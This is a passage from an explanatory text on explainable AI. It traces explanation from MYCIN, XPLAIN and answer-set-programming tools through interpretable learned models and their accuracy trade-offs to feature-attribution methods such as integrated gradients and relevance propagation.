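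Their running example has two main rules: the owner sells any old donkey that is not a musician, and any donkey the owner does not sell is a musician. For a 25-year-old donkey, the rules give two answer sets, one in which it is sold and one in which it is a musician. The system s(CASP) searches backwards from a question, much as MYCIN did, and its search produces an explanation as a by-product. When a user asks why the donkey is sold, it prints that the donkey is old and that there is no evidence that it is a musician. It adds that this lack of evidence depends on assuming that the donkey is sold. The explanation is circular because the rules themselves are circular and allow either outcome, so an accurate explanation has to show that the program assumed one of them.

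Most other ASP tools start from a finished answer set and reconstruct reasoning that supports it, so Eiter and colleagues class them as post-hoc. The reconstructed reasoning can follow correctly from the program's rules yet differ from the steps the solver took. Reconstruction can also be slow when the problem is large or hard to solve.

Some of these tools can answer questions like "why this and not that?" Suppose the programmer adds a constraint that no donkey over 21 may be a musician, and a user asks why the donkey was sold instead of becoming one. The explanation gives the rules that led to the sale and identifies the age limit as the constraint that would have to be removed for the donkey to become a musician.

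In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) apply two ASP explanation tools to articles of the Italian Criminal Code. With the first, xclingo2, they attach an English message to each rule, with blanks for names. For a sample case, the output is an indented tree whose top line is that Carlo caused injuries to Beatrice. The lines below give the grounds, that he caused her a skin lesion and intended to harm her. Across 30 test cases, these explanations took 0.078 seconds on average, while graphs from the second tool, xASP, took 1.65 seconds. A judge would care more about the wording than the speed. The programmer wrote the top line's opening words, "It is evident that", into the message, and nothing in the rule corresponds to them. MYCIN's templates produced stiffer wording but left less room for such additions.

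Rules with exceptions need a further kind of explanation. *Understanding Rulelog Computations in Silk* (Andersen, Benyo and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which one rule can defeat another. In one example, a rule states that every eukaryotic cell has a nucleus, and a higher-priority rule states that red blood cells do not. When a user asks whether a red blood cell has a nucleus, Silk displays both arguments, marks the first as defeated and shows the priority that decided between them.

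Silk also rewrites its rules into a simpler form before running them, so the rules that run can look very different from the ones people wrote. An early version generated extra rules to keep track of explanations, and a single rule about cell biology produced 98 of them. The developers switched to building an explanation only when a user asks for one. Users can also write rules that turn parts of an explanation into English, summarise them or leave them out.

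Long explanations remain an open problem in answer set programming, where the user of a large program may have to trace many rules. Eiter and colleagues point to recent work on two ways to shorten explanations. Grouping related details helped people understand an explanation, and leaving out irrelevant details reduced the mental effort it required.

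## Why were rule traces not enough?

A rule trace does not show why anyone should believe the rules, or why the program tried them in a particular order. Both gaps became obvious at Stanford when William Clancey developed GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. The team had assumed that rules taken from experts would make good teaching material. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an analysis Clancey first published in 1983, describes the team's surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

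### What two rules leave out

One rule in MYCIN was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8 years old. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he understood all the words but not why the rule was correct. It is correct because the drug collects in a child's developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN could give the right advice without this information, so nobody had entered it.

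A doctor who knows that tetracycline can discolour children's teeth also knows when to break the rule against prescribing it to them. If the infection might kill the child, discoloured teeth matter less, and the doctor may prescribe tetracycline.

The steroids rule, Rule 543, has a different gap. It has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. If all four hold, it gives some support to *E. coli* and two other bacteria as the cause.

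The order of the rule's conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them in sequence and turned most of them into broader questions. To test for meningitis, for example, it tried every rule that could classify the infection. The rule's writer listed meningitis first, then bacteria, then steroids, so MYCIN settled general questions before specific ones. A teacher would explain this sensible plan to a student, but the plan was not stated anywhere in MYCIN, so the program could not explain why it tested for meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial.

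Other parts of the order were arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it considered alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) only because somebody had entered the alcoholism rule first. A student watching the questions could not tell which parts of the order were deliberate.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds. Strategy is the plan for deciding what to investigate next. Structure is the classification of symptoms and diseases that the plan relies on. Support is the reason for believing a rule.

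For the steroids rule, the strategy is to look for anything that widens the range of possible causes. The structure lists steroids among the factors that weaken a patient's defences, and *E. coli* among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. The support is that steroids impair the immune response, which allows bacteria normally found in the body to cause an infection. MYCIN's knowledge base lacked even elementary structure, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

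Clancey found four kinds of justification for MYCIN's rules:

| Justification | Why the rule holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Members of a class share certain properties | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* |
| Cause | One thing brings about another | Steroids make certain infections more likely |
| World fact | It is common knowledge | A male patient is not pregnant |
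| Domain fact | It follows from a definition in the field | A patient has not had an adequate dose of an oral drug that the gut absorbs poorly |

One sentence is enough to explain a property, a definition or a piece of common knowledge, but a causal explanation can always go deeper. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could start with stained teeth, then cover deposits in bone and chemical bonding. Clancey argued that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar. Most accept the tetracycline rule when they hear about the teeth, because they already know that doctors avoid drugs with harmful side effects.

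He demonstrated the idea with a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

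When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or did so only slowly and tentatively. He concluded that they were not recalling steps they had consciously taken. He gives no counts, so it is unclear how common this was. If he was right, a program that explains the cause behind a rule may be adding something that neither the program nor the expert used to reach the decision.

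A reason can also be useful without being true. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, but it still helps students remember the rule.

By 1993 Clancey had changed his mind about support, though he still thought the three-part framework held up. He had originally seen a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now called it a design rationale, which should record what was wrong with an earlier version of the model in use. He thought people could always find further arguments for or against a rule as circumstances changed. On this view, a bank's figures on past defaults record why it adopted its debt rule but do not settle whether the rule is right. Clancey said if he were starting again, he would give students MYCIN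 and challenge them to find cases it got wrong and explain why.

### Making the strategy explicit

MYCIN's developers had already experimented with meta-rules, which control the order in which a program tries its other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule put rules about the Enterobacteriaceae before rules about gram-positive rods. This order followed the principle of considering common causes first, but the meta-rule didn't state that principle, so a student who read it would learn nothing about how to approach other infections.

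Clancey's group reorganised MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN, which has general meta-rules and a separate classification of diseases. One meta-rule directs the program to investigate unusual causes of the current hypothesis, after a similar rule has covered the common ones. If the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up its unusual causes, finds gram-negative rods and two other groups of bacteria, and investigates each in turn. A low white blood cell count would be evidence for gram-negative rods, but the program first asks more broadly whether anything has weakened the patient's defences. The same meta-rules could work for another disease with a different classification, and they give students a plan to copy.

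The conversion took many hours of discussion with the people who wrote the original rules, because nobody had recorded what the individual conditions were for. Clancey also acknowledged that NEOMYCIN still left some ordering choices implicit, and that none of the systems he analysed represented support. In 1993 he noted that specifying exactly when a strategy applies makes a program collect more information, and may prevent it from using the strategy in a case where it would have helped.

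### Keeping the reasons

William Swartout, then at MIT, studied how programs could justify their advice. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The toxic dose is not far above the useful one, so the program reduced the dose for patients with signs of unusual sensitivity. It explained itself by translating its code into English. When a user asked how it checked calcium, it printed that it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to "the reasons of reduction". The second step was only record-keeping, and the explanation left out the medical reason for the first, which is that high calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares the program to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

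In spring 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask him questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a value, and others asked why its advice made sense. Others did not understand the program's own questions, and one asked whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but not changing. Swartout did no formal analysis, so the trials show what kinds of questions people asked but not how often.

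His next system addressed the questions about why the advice made sense. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes an automatic programmer, a program that writes another program, which keeps a record of its reasons as it works:

1. The developer enters facts about the field. For example, low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis can each disturb the heart's control of its own rhythm, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous irregular heartbeat.
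2. The developer also enters general principles. One states that if some finding adds to a danger posed by a drug, the program should check for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present.
3. The automatic programmer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into smaller goals. For the goal of anticipating toxicity, it compares the principle with the facts, finds that both low potassium and high calcium fit, and writes a check for each.
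4. It continues until only basic operations such as addition remain, and saves the whole tree of goals with the facts and principles behind it.

When a doctor asks why the finished program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN looks up the saved reasons. It answers that the program is anticipating toxicity, describes how low potassium and digitalis affect the heart, and adds that the program will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

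A lending program written in this way could give Applicant A a fuller explanation. The bank would enter the fact that high debt makes missed repayments more likely, and a principle about refusing loans when that risk is present. Applicant A would then learn why the bank has the debt rule, as well as that the rule had applied.

Writing down the reasons also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a sensitivity to digitalis and multiplied the dose by 0.67. Under XPLAIN's principle, a condition counted as a sensitivity only if its effects added to those of the drug, and the effects of myxedema did not. Swartout found in the medical literature that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation. A trace of the old program would have shown the dose reduction accurately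 without revealing the error.

XPLAIN's justifications are faithful in that the automatic programmer used them to write the program, but they are only as good as the facts and principles the developer enters. Swartout reimplemented major portions of the old program but not all of it, and XPLAIN could not explain some of its own requirements, including the one that revealed the mistake about myxedema.

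The Explainable Expert Systems project followed XPLAIN. According to Mueller and colleagues, it generated both the expert system and its explanations from the same high-level description of the knowledge. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues report in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) that this description covered strategy, the reasons for the program's actions and the definitions of terms. They add that developers were slow to adopt the approach because it required extra work that didn't help with the system's main task of reasoning.

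### Fitting the explanation to the user

Even when the reasons are available, a program needs a way to select how many to give. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes a 1982 prototype that shortened a chain of causes to suit the user. The developer rated the complexity of each concept, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program normally showed concepts whose complexity was between the user's expertise level and two points above it. It always included the end of the chain, and could add other concepts based on a separate rating for importance.

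In one example, an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones through several intermediate steps. A user at level 3 sees only that the gland causes high blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program raises the upper limit by two points and adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine to the explanation. A user at level 7 who asks how the gland causes bone breakdown gets the cell biology. The shortened explanations omit steps but keep the order of the program's reasoning.

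Wick and Thompson dropped that restriction in their Reconstructive Explainer, or Rex. As Barzilay and colleagues describe it, the expert system runs unchanged, and a separate process then uses its own knowledge of the subject to build a causal chain from the input data to the system's conclusion. This chain can be easier to follow than the original reasoning because it need not include every step and false start. It can also differ from how the system reached its conclusion, so it is a less faithful explanation.

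Applicant B's case shows both effects. The rule trace listed only the missing job. If B's debts were already on file, a reconstructive explainer could include them too, but B might then believe that the program had used them in its decision.

Barzilay and colleagues objected to Rex because it repeated much of the reasoning the expert system had already done. In their own program, which recommended computer security measures, the expert system filled in a second, simpler representation for explanations as it worked. The system's rules linked a defence to a type of damage through a relation with five parts, including locations and anything that could cancel the defence. The simpler representation recorded only that the defence prevented the damage.

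### What users wanted and what persuaded them

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians what they would require from a computer system that gave medical advice. Eighty-five had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

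The physicians rated a system's ability to explain its decisions highest, at an average of 1.42, followed by portability and flexibility at 1.14. They rated the requirement that a system never make an incorrect diagnosis at −0.45. Their requirements differed little by specialty, type of practice or experience with computers.

The ratings do not quite support Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The physicians did not insist on perfection, but nobody asked them to choose between a more accurate system and one that explained itself better. Almost half had no experience with computers, so many were guessing what they would want. All of them either had links to Stanford or had chosen to take the course.

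In *Anticipating the Second Decade* (1984), Shortliffe and Clancey wrote that no existing system met all six of the physicians' top requirements. They added that researchers had evaluated most medical systems only on the accuracy of their decisions.

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) compared three types of explanation: a trace of the system's reasoning, a justification and an account of its strategy. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications did most to change the auditors' attitudes. This result fits Clancey's and Swartout's criticism of rule traces, although the sample was small.

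Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Users in those fields are also least able to notice when a convincing justification supports a bad recommendation. Mueller and colleagues warn that a justification can be deceptive, for example by appealing to the reputation of the physicians who contributed to a system without helping users understand its limits.

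People tend not to use even good explanations if getting them takes too much effort, so it helps to show explanations automatically where they do not get in the way. MYCIN's users could add a number to the WHY command to get a summary of several rules at once, but Wallis and Shortliffe report that users seldom did this.

### Which problems return with neural networks

Research on explanation declined with expert systems. Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "explainability winter". Neural networks then revived interest in the subject, and Mueller and colleagues expected some of the old complaints to return, including explanations with the wrong level of detail or nonsensical wording. They also thought developers might struggle to produce even the kinds of explanation that critics had found inadequate in the early 1980s. Expert systems, unlike neural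 networks, started with rules that people had put into words. However, Mueller and colleagues noted that developers now had much better graphics, animation and interactive dialogue for presenting explanations.

Neural networks also lack stated reasons for their calculations, and this gap is harder to fill than it was for rules. A doctor or a textbook could supply the reason for the tetracycline rule, but nobody wrote a network's weights, so there is no one to ask for the reasons behind them. XPLAIN's solution would not help, because a complete record of training would show how each adjustment changed the weights but would not give a medical or financial reason for them. The other problem with rules, a plan hidden in the order of their conditions, does not recur in the same form because nobody writes a network's calculations as an ordered list of conditions.

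The remaining option is to work backwards from the finished model, as post-hoc methods do. Swartout considered this for ordinary programs in 1983, and it appealed to him because it might explain programs whose programmers had never planned for explanation. But he expected it to require as much background knowledge as writing the program, and he warned that the results could be ambiguous, as they are for the small loan network.

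## Which learned models can be read directly, and what does that cost?

Developers can train a model that people can read directly, instead of trying to explain an opaque one afterwards. The main options are rule lists, small decision trees, additive models and, for images, prototype networks. On tabular data, these models are often nearly as accurate as opaque ones, although the newest opaque models are clearly ahead on one large benchmark.

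### How size affects transparency

A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The tree for the bank's policy needs only three questions: whether debt is high, whether income is good, and whether the job is steady. A person can work through this tree mentally, so it is simulatable, the highest of the three levels of transparency that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define.

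A tree with several hundred questions is usually only decomposable, meaning that a person can check any one question or branch but cannot keep the whole tree in mind. If the tree grows further and its questions combine inputs in complicated ways, it becomes only algorithmically transparent, and people need mathematical tools to work out how it behaves. Rule lists move down the same levels as they gain rules and conditions per rule.

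Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not say how many rules or questions are too many, but Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Whether a model can be read also depends on its inputs. A tree with only two questions is not even decomposable if one of them concerns "factor 3", a statistical blend of forty account variables.

### Learning a rule list

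Rudin reproduces a rule list, learned from data from Broward County, Florida, that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

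The reader starts at the top of the rule list and stops at the first rule that fits. For someone with two prior offences, the list predicts arrest if they are 22 but not if they are 30.

A program called CORELS learned this list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose CORELS learned the bank's policy from equal numbers of the eight kinds of applicant. A list that refused everyone would be wrong about one applicant in eight, and the approval rule would correct this error. CORELS would add the rule if λ were below 0.125 and refuse everyone if it were higher.

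Older methods usually build rules and trees greedily, adding whichever condition helps most at each step and pruning afterwards. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. CORELS finds the best possible rule list under its formula. It uses mathematical theorems to rule out most candidates without checking them, and took less than a minute on the Florida data. One limitation is that somebody must first convert every input to yes/no form, as Krishnamoorthy (2026) notes in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*.

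### Additive models and prototype networks

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, the x's are the inputs, and each f is a curve learned from the data. The curve for age, for example, might be flat up to 50 and then rise. People can read the model as a set of charts, one for each input. To explain one prediction, they take a value from each chart and add them up. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes such explanations as exact, because the model uses these same values to calculate its prediction.

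The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a widely used additive model. It builds a curve for each input through many small corrections, one input at a time. It can then add charts for pairs of inputs, choosing the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. Krishnamoorthy points out that this procedure can miss a pair of inputs that predict the outcome together but not separately.

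The small loan network is equivalent to an additive model with one pairwise term. It gives 2 points for a good income, 1 for a steady job and 2 more for having both, and subtracts 3 for high debt. The scores are unchanged, but the reader no longer needs to know about the hidden unit. Larger networks generally cannot be rewritten this way because their layers mix many inputs.

Rules and curves work poorly with pixels as inputs, so Rudin recommends prototype networks for images. A prototype network selects parts of its training images as typical examples, or prototypes, such as the head of a particular bird species. It compares parts of a new picture with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. A user who asks why the network identified a bird as a clay-colored sparrow can see the matching heads, throats and feathers side by side.

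The matches are part of the network's calculation, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. However, ordinary network layers determine what counts as similar, so the user can see that the network matched two heads but not whether it relied on their shape, their colour or the lighting.

### Should transparent models replace opaque ones?

Rudin argues for transparent models in high-stakes decisions because post-hoc explanations can be wrong and opaque models can hide mistakes and omissions. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, and the mistakes are independent, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but some may not know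 that COMPAS leaves it out. The Florida rule list had similar error rates to COMPAS on the same data, and people can easily see what it leaves out.

COMPAS is better evidence against secret models than against complex ones. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed it without machine learning and that people could probably interpret it if the company published it.

Rudin also argues that accurate transparent models are likely to exist, because a limited amount of data usually allows many different models to predict about equally well, and a large enough collection of such models probably includes a simple one. This does not guarantee a simple model, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time. Companies also have little reason to look, because few customers would pay for each prediction from a three-rule list. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes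 decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also reject post-hoc explanations for end users, but they would keep the opaque models and replace the explanations. They argue that if an explaining model fully matched the original, both would be interpretable and the explaining model would be superfluous, while if it didn't match, people would need a third model to explain the difference, and so on without end. They mainly propose that experts in the relevant field test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify the system. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. They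 also propose systems adapted to particular groups of users, continued study of models' internals by developers, and research on when AI outputs count as scientific knowledge.

The argument about endless explanations is too strict, because a partial explanation can be useful without another model to explain it if people can test how often it is right. Certification is difficult in lending because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and it would give Applicant A no reason for the refusal.

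Afroogh and colleagues exclude inherently interpretable models from their scope and concentrate on deep networks, including language models. Rudin's solution is not currently available for language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where feasible. But they say language models and other foundation models (large models trained for many uses) "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations", and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for them.

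### The cost in accuracy

Rudin wrote that transparent models often match opaque ones on structured data with meaningful inputs. Krishnamoorthy compared several models on 24 real-world tabular datasets from areas such as credit, marketing and health. The accuracy measure, AUC, is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives the number of parts a person would have to inspect.

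| Model | Type | Average AUC | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Opaque, many trees combined | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | Additive | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | Opaque, many trees combined | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Weighted rules and inputs | 0.9003 | 133 |

The EBM was almost as accurate as the best opaque model, but it had more parts than XGBoost. It is easier to read because each part belongs to a chart for one or two inputs, whereas XGBoost spreads an input's effects across many trees, but nobody could work through its 2,278 parts mentally. RuleFit, which selects rules from a collection of trees, was much smaller and lost about 0.009 in AUC. Its 133 parts are still far too many to keep in mind at once.

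In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller difference. They trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 Americans. In the main comparison, the EBM reached an AUC of 0.8430 and the best model, TabICL, reached 0.8440. TabICL is a tabular foundation model, which makes predictions for a new table without separate training on it. It took about 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

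The EBM compares less well on a broader benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), which ranks models with Elo ratings, as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on one tabular foundation model, the benchmark's 51 datasets came from 1,053 candidates. With tuning and ensembling, the EBM scored 1292 and LightGBM 1532. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the EBM would do better than LightGBM on about one dataset in five.

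Elo ratings measure how often a model wins but not by how much. *TabArena* also reports that the best method on each dataset had, on average, 14.4% less error than the EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.908, closing 14.4% of the gap to a perfect score would raise it to about 0.921. A difference of this size could matter to a bank with millions of applicants, but the lower AUC might be worth accepting for a model that staff can check.

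Tabular foundation models have since moved further ahead. A November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) rates the leading one, Kumo-Tabular, at 1957 and tuned and ensembled LightGBM at 1411. These ratings are not comparable with the 2025 figures, but if EBMs still trail LightGBM, they are now far behind Kumo-Tabular. *TabTune* (2025) put the foundation models' typical accuracy gain over boosted trees such as LightGBM at 2 to 4 percentage points. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes the internal processing of tabular foundation models as opaque. The claim that models for tabular data can be transparent without losing accuracy was easier to defend in 2019, though it still holds for some datasets, including the heart survey.

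There is less evidence for images. Rudin reported that prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, but gave no figures. Image models have also changed a great deal since. General-purpose language models have no transparent equivalent to compare them with.

### Readable rules can still mislead

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list rule learners among the models that need no post-hoc explanation. This is reasonable when people want to know what a short rule list computes, but they may also need to know why a learned pattern exists.

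The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that a rule learner had produced a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have endangered those patients. The rule was easy to read, but only someone who knew how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma could recognize the problem.

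Someone who writes a rule by hand might know the reason for it, but a learned rule comes only from data. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues warn that the correlations machine-learning models find may not be causal.

The heart survey had a similar problem. With all the available inputs, every model reached an AUC of about 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues classed two of those inputs, a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, as likely consequences of the outcome. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, so the EBM had relied on them too, even though it was readable.

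Readable models make some problems easier to investigate. At the chosen threshold, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues first deleted every chart that involved sex, which reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3. A gap remained because other inputs carried information related to sex. They then also adjusted the starting score for each group, which reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

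Setting a separate threshold for each sex made the results about as fair by this measure as editing the EBM did, even with the opaque XGBoost. Editing the EBM, however, left a record of exactly what had changed.

### Using language models to write rules

Language models can also help produce readable models. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, use one to write medical prediction rules as a short computer program:

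1. A statistical analysis of the training data identifies inputs that may be useful for prediction.
2. The language model suggests relevant medical knowledge and thresholds, based on what the inputs mean.
3. It writes a first program from this evidence. The program either follows branches, like a decision tree, or adds up points for the conditions a patient meets.
4. It makes small edits in response to the program's errors, and the system keeps each valid version.
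5. The system selects a version by its results on validation data.

If hospitals start recording a new measurement, the language model revises the existing program instead of starting again. Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of leading methods, with the clearest advantages on small datasets and rare outcomes.

The finished program is ordinary code, so a trace of it is as faithful as a MYCIN trace. The reasons for its rules are less certain, because a threshold may come from a language model's suggestion, whereas XPLAIN recorded the medical facts and principles that a developer had entered. A doctor can see that the program treats patients over 65 differently, but still has to check whether there is a good medical reason. The saved versions help with auditing because they show when the threshold changed, but they do not show whether it is justified.

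Experts can also keep control of the rules. In *Beyond Black-Box AI*, Kang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point to PEIRS, an older system with about 950 rules that added comments to laboratory results. Pathologists maintained it without programmers. The system was far too large to simulate mentally, but they could still extend it by adding rules gradually.

Kang and colleagues describe combining rules with a language model for dementia care. The rules check a patient's test results and flag probable Alzheimer's disease, and the language model then drafts a plan for further tests and treatment. A trace of the rules could explain the flag but not the language model's choice of treatment.

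## How do feature-attribution methods explain a neural network?

Feature-attribution methods explain one output of a network by giving each input a score for how much it contributed. For an image, the inputs are pixels, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with red for pixels that raised the output and blue for pixels that lowered it. For Applicant A, who has a good income, a steady job and high debt, a method returns three numbers to explain the loan network's score of 2.

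The methods give different numbers even on a network this small, because income and job interact. The last term of the formula 2I + E − 3D + 2·max(0, I + E − 1) gives A two points for having both, and each method divides these points differently. Debt is easier to handle because it has a separate term.

### Gradients

Training software already calculates gradients, so they cost little to obtain. The method called gradient times input uses them directly:

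contribution of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the network's output, xᵢ is the value of the input and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient.

The hidden unit is active for Applicant A, so a slight rise in income raises the score both directly, with a weight of 2, and through the hidden unit, also with a weight of 2. The gradient for income is therefore 4. The gradients for job and debt are 3 and −3. All of A's inputs equal 1, so the contributions are also 4, 3 and −3. They sum to 4, although the score is 2. The remaining −2 comes from the hidden unit's constant of −1, which the network multiplies by 2 and which belongs to no input.

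A more serious problem arises when a network's output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, even though the output depends on nothing else. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows the same flattening in an image network that predicts with very high confidence.

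Gradients also depend on how the network treats values that may never occur, such as an income halfway between yes and no. Suppose the bank replaced the last term of the formula with 2·max(0, 2I + 2E − 3). All eight kinds of applicant would keep their scores, but gradient times input for A would change to 6, 5 and −3.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the change in each input:

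contribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline is x′, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

The baseline for A is an applicant with no good income, no steady job and no high debt, or (0,0,0). All three inputs rise together from 0 to 1, and the hidden unit becomes active halfway. The gradient for income is 2 over the first half of the path and 4 over the second, so it averages 3. The gradient for the job goes from 1 to 3 and averages 2, and the gradient for debt stays at −3. The contributions are therefore 3, 2 and −3. Their sum, 2, equals the difference between A's score and the baseline's score of 0.

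In practice, software adds up the gradients at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is too far from the correct total.

They justify the method by a list of axioms, or properties that any attribution should have:

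- The contributions sum to the difference between the output and the baseline's output (completeness).
- If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- A feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions (implementation invariance).
- If a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
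- Two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

Integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path from baseline to input that has all these properties.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the amount at each unit its relevance. A unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

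share passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times the weight of its connection to j, and zⱼ is the total input to j, including j's constant term.

For Applicant A, the output of 2 is the sum of 2 from income, 1 from the job, −3 from debt and 2 from the hidden unit. The hidden unit received 1 from income, 1 from the job and −1 from its constant, a total of 1. Dividing its relevance of 2 in these proportions gives 2 to income, 2 to the job and −2 to the constant. The totals are therefore 4 for income, 3 for the job and −3 for debt, with the remaining −2 assigned to the constant.

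This matches gradient times input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a common version of relevance propagation always matches gradient times input when every nonlinear function in the network is max(0, x). Bach and colleagues also allow the constant's share to be returned to the inputs. Splitting the −2 equally between income and job gives 3, 2 and −3, the same values as integrated gradients.

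Relevance propagation has several versions. The basic formula produces enormous shares when its denominator, zⱼ, is close to zero, so one rule adds a small number to the denominator, which loses some relevance. Another rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used the first rule for the network's final layers and the second for its image-processing layers. Bach and colleagues define relevance propagation as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, so a heat map should be reported with the rules used to produce it.

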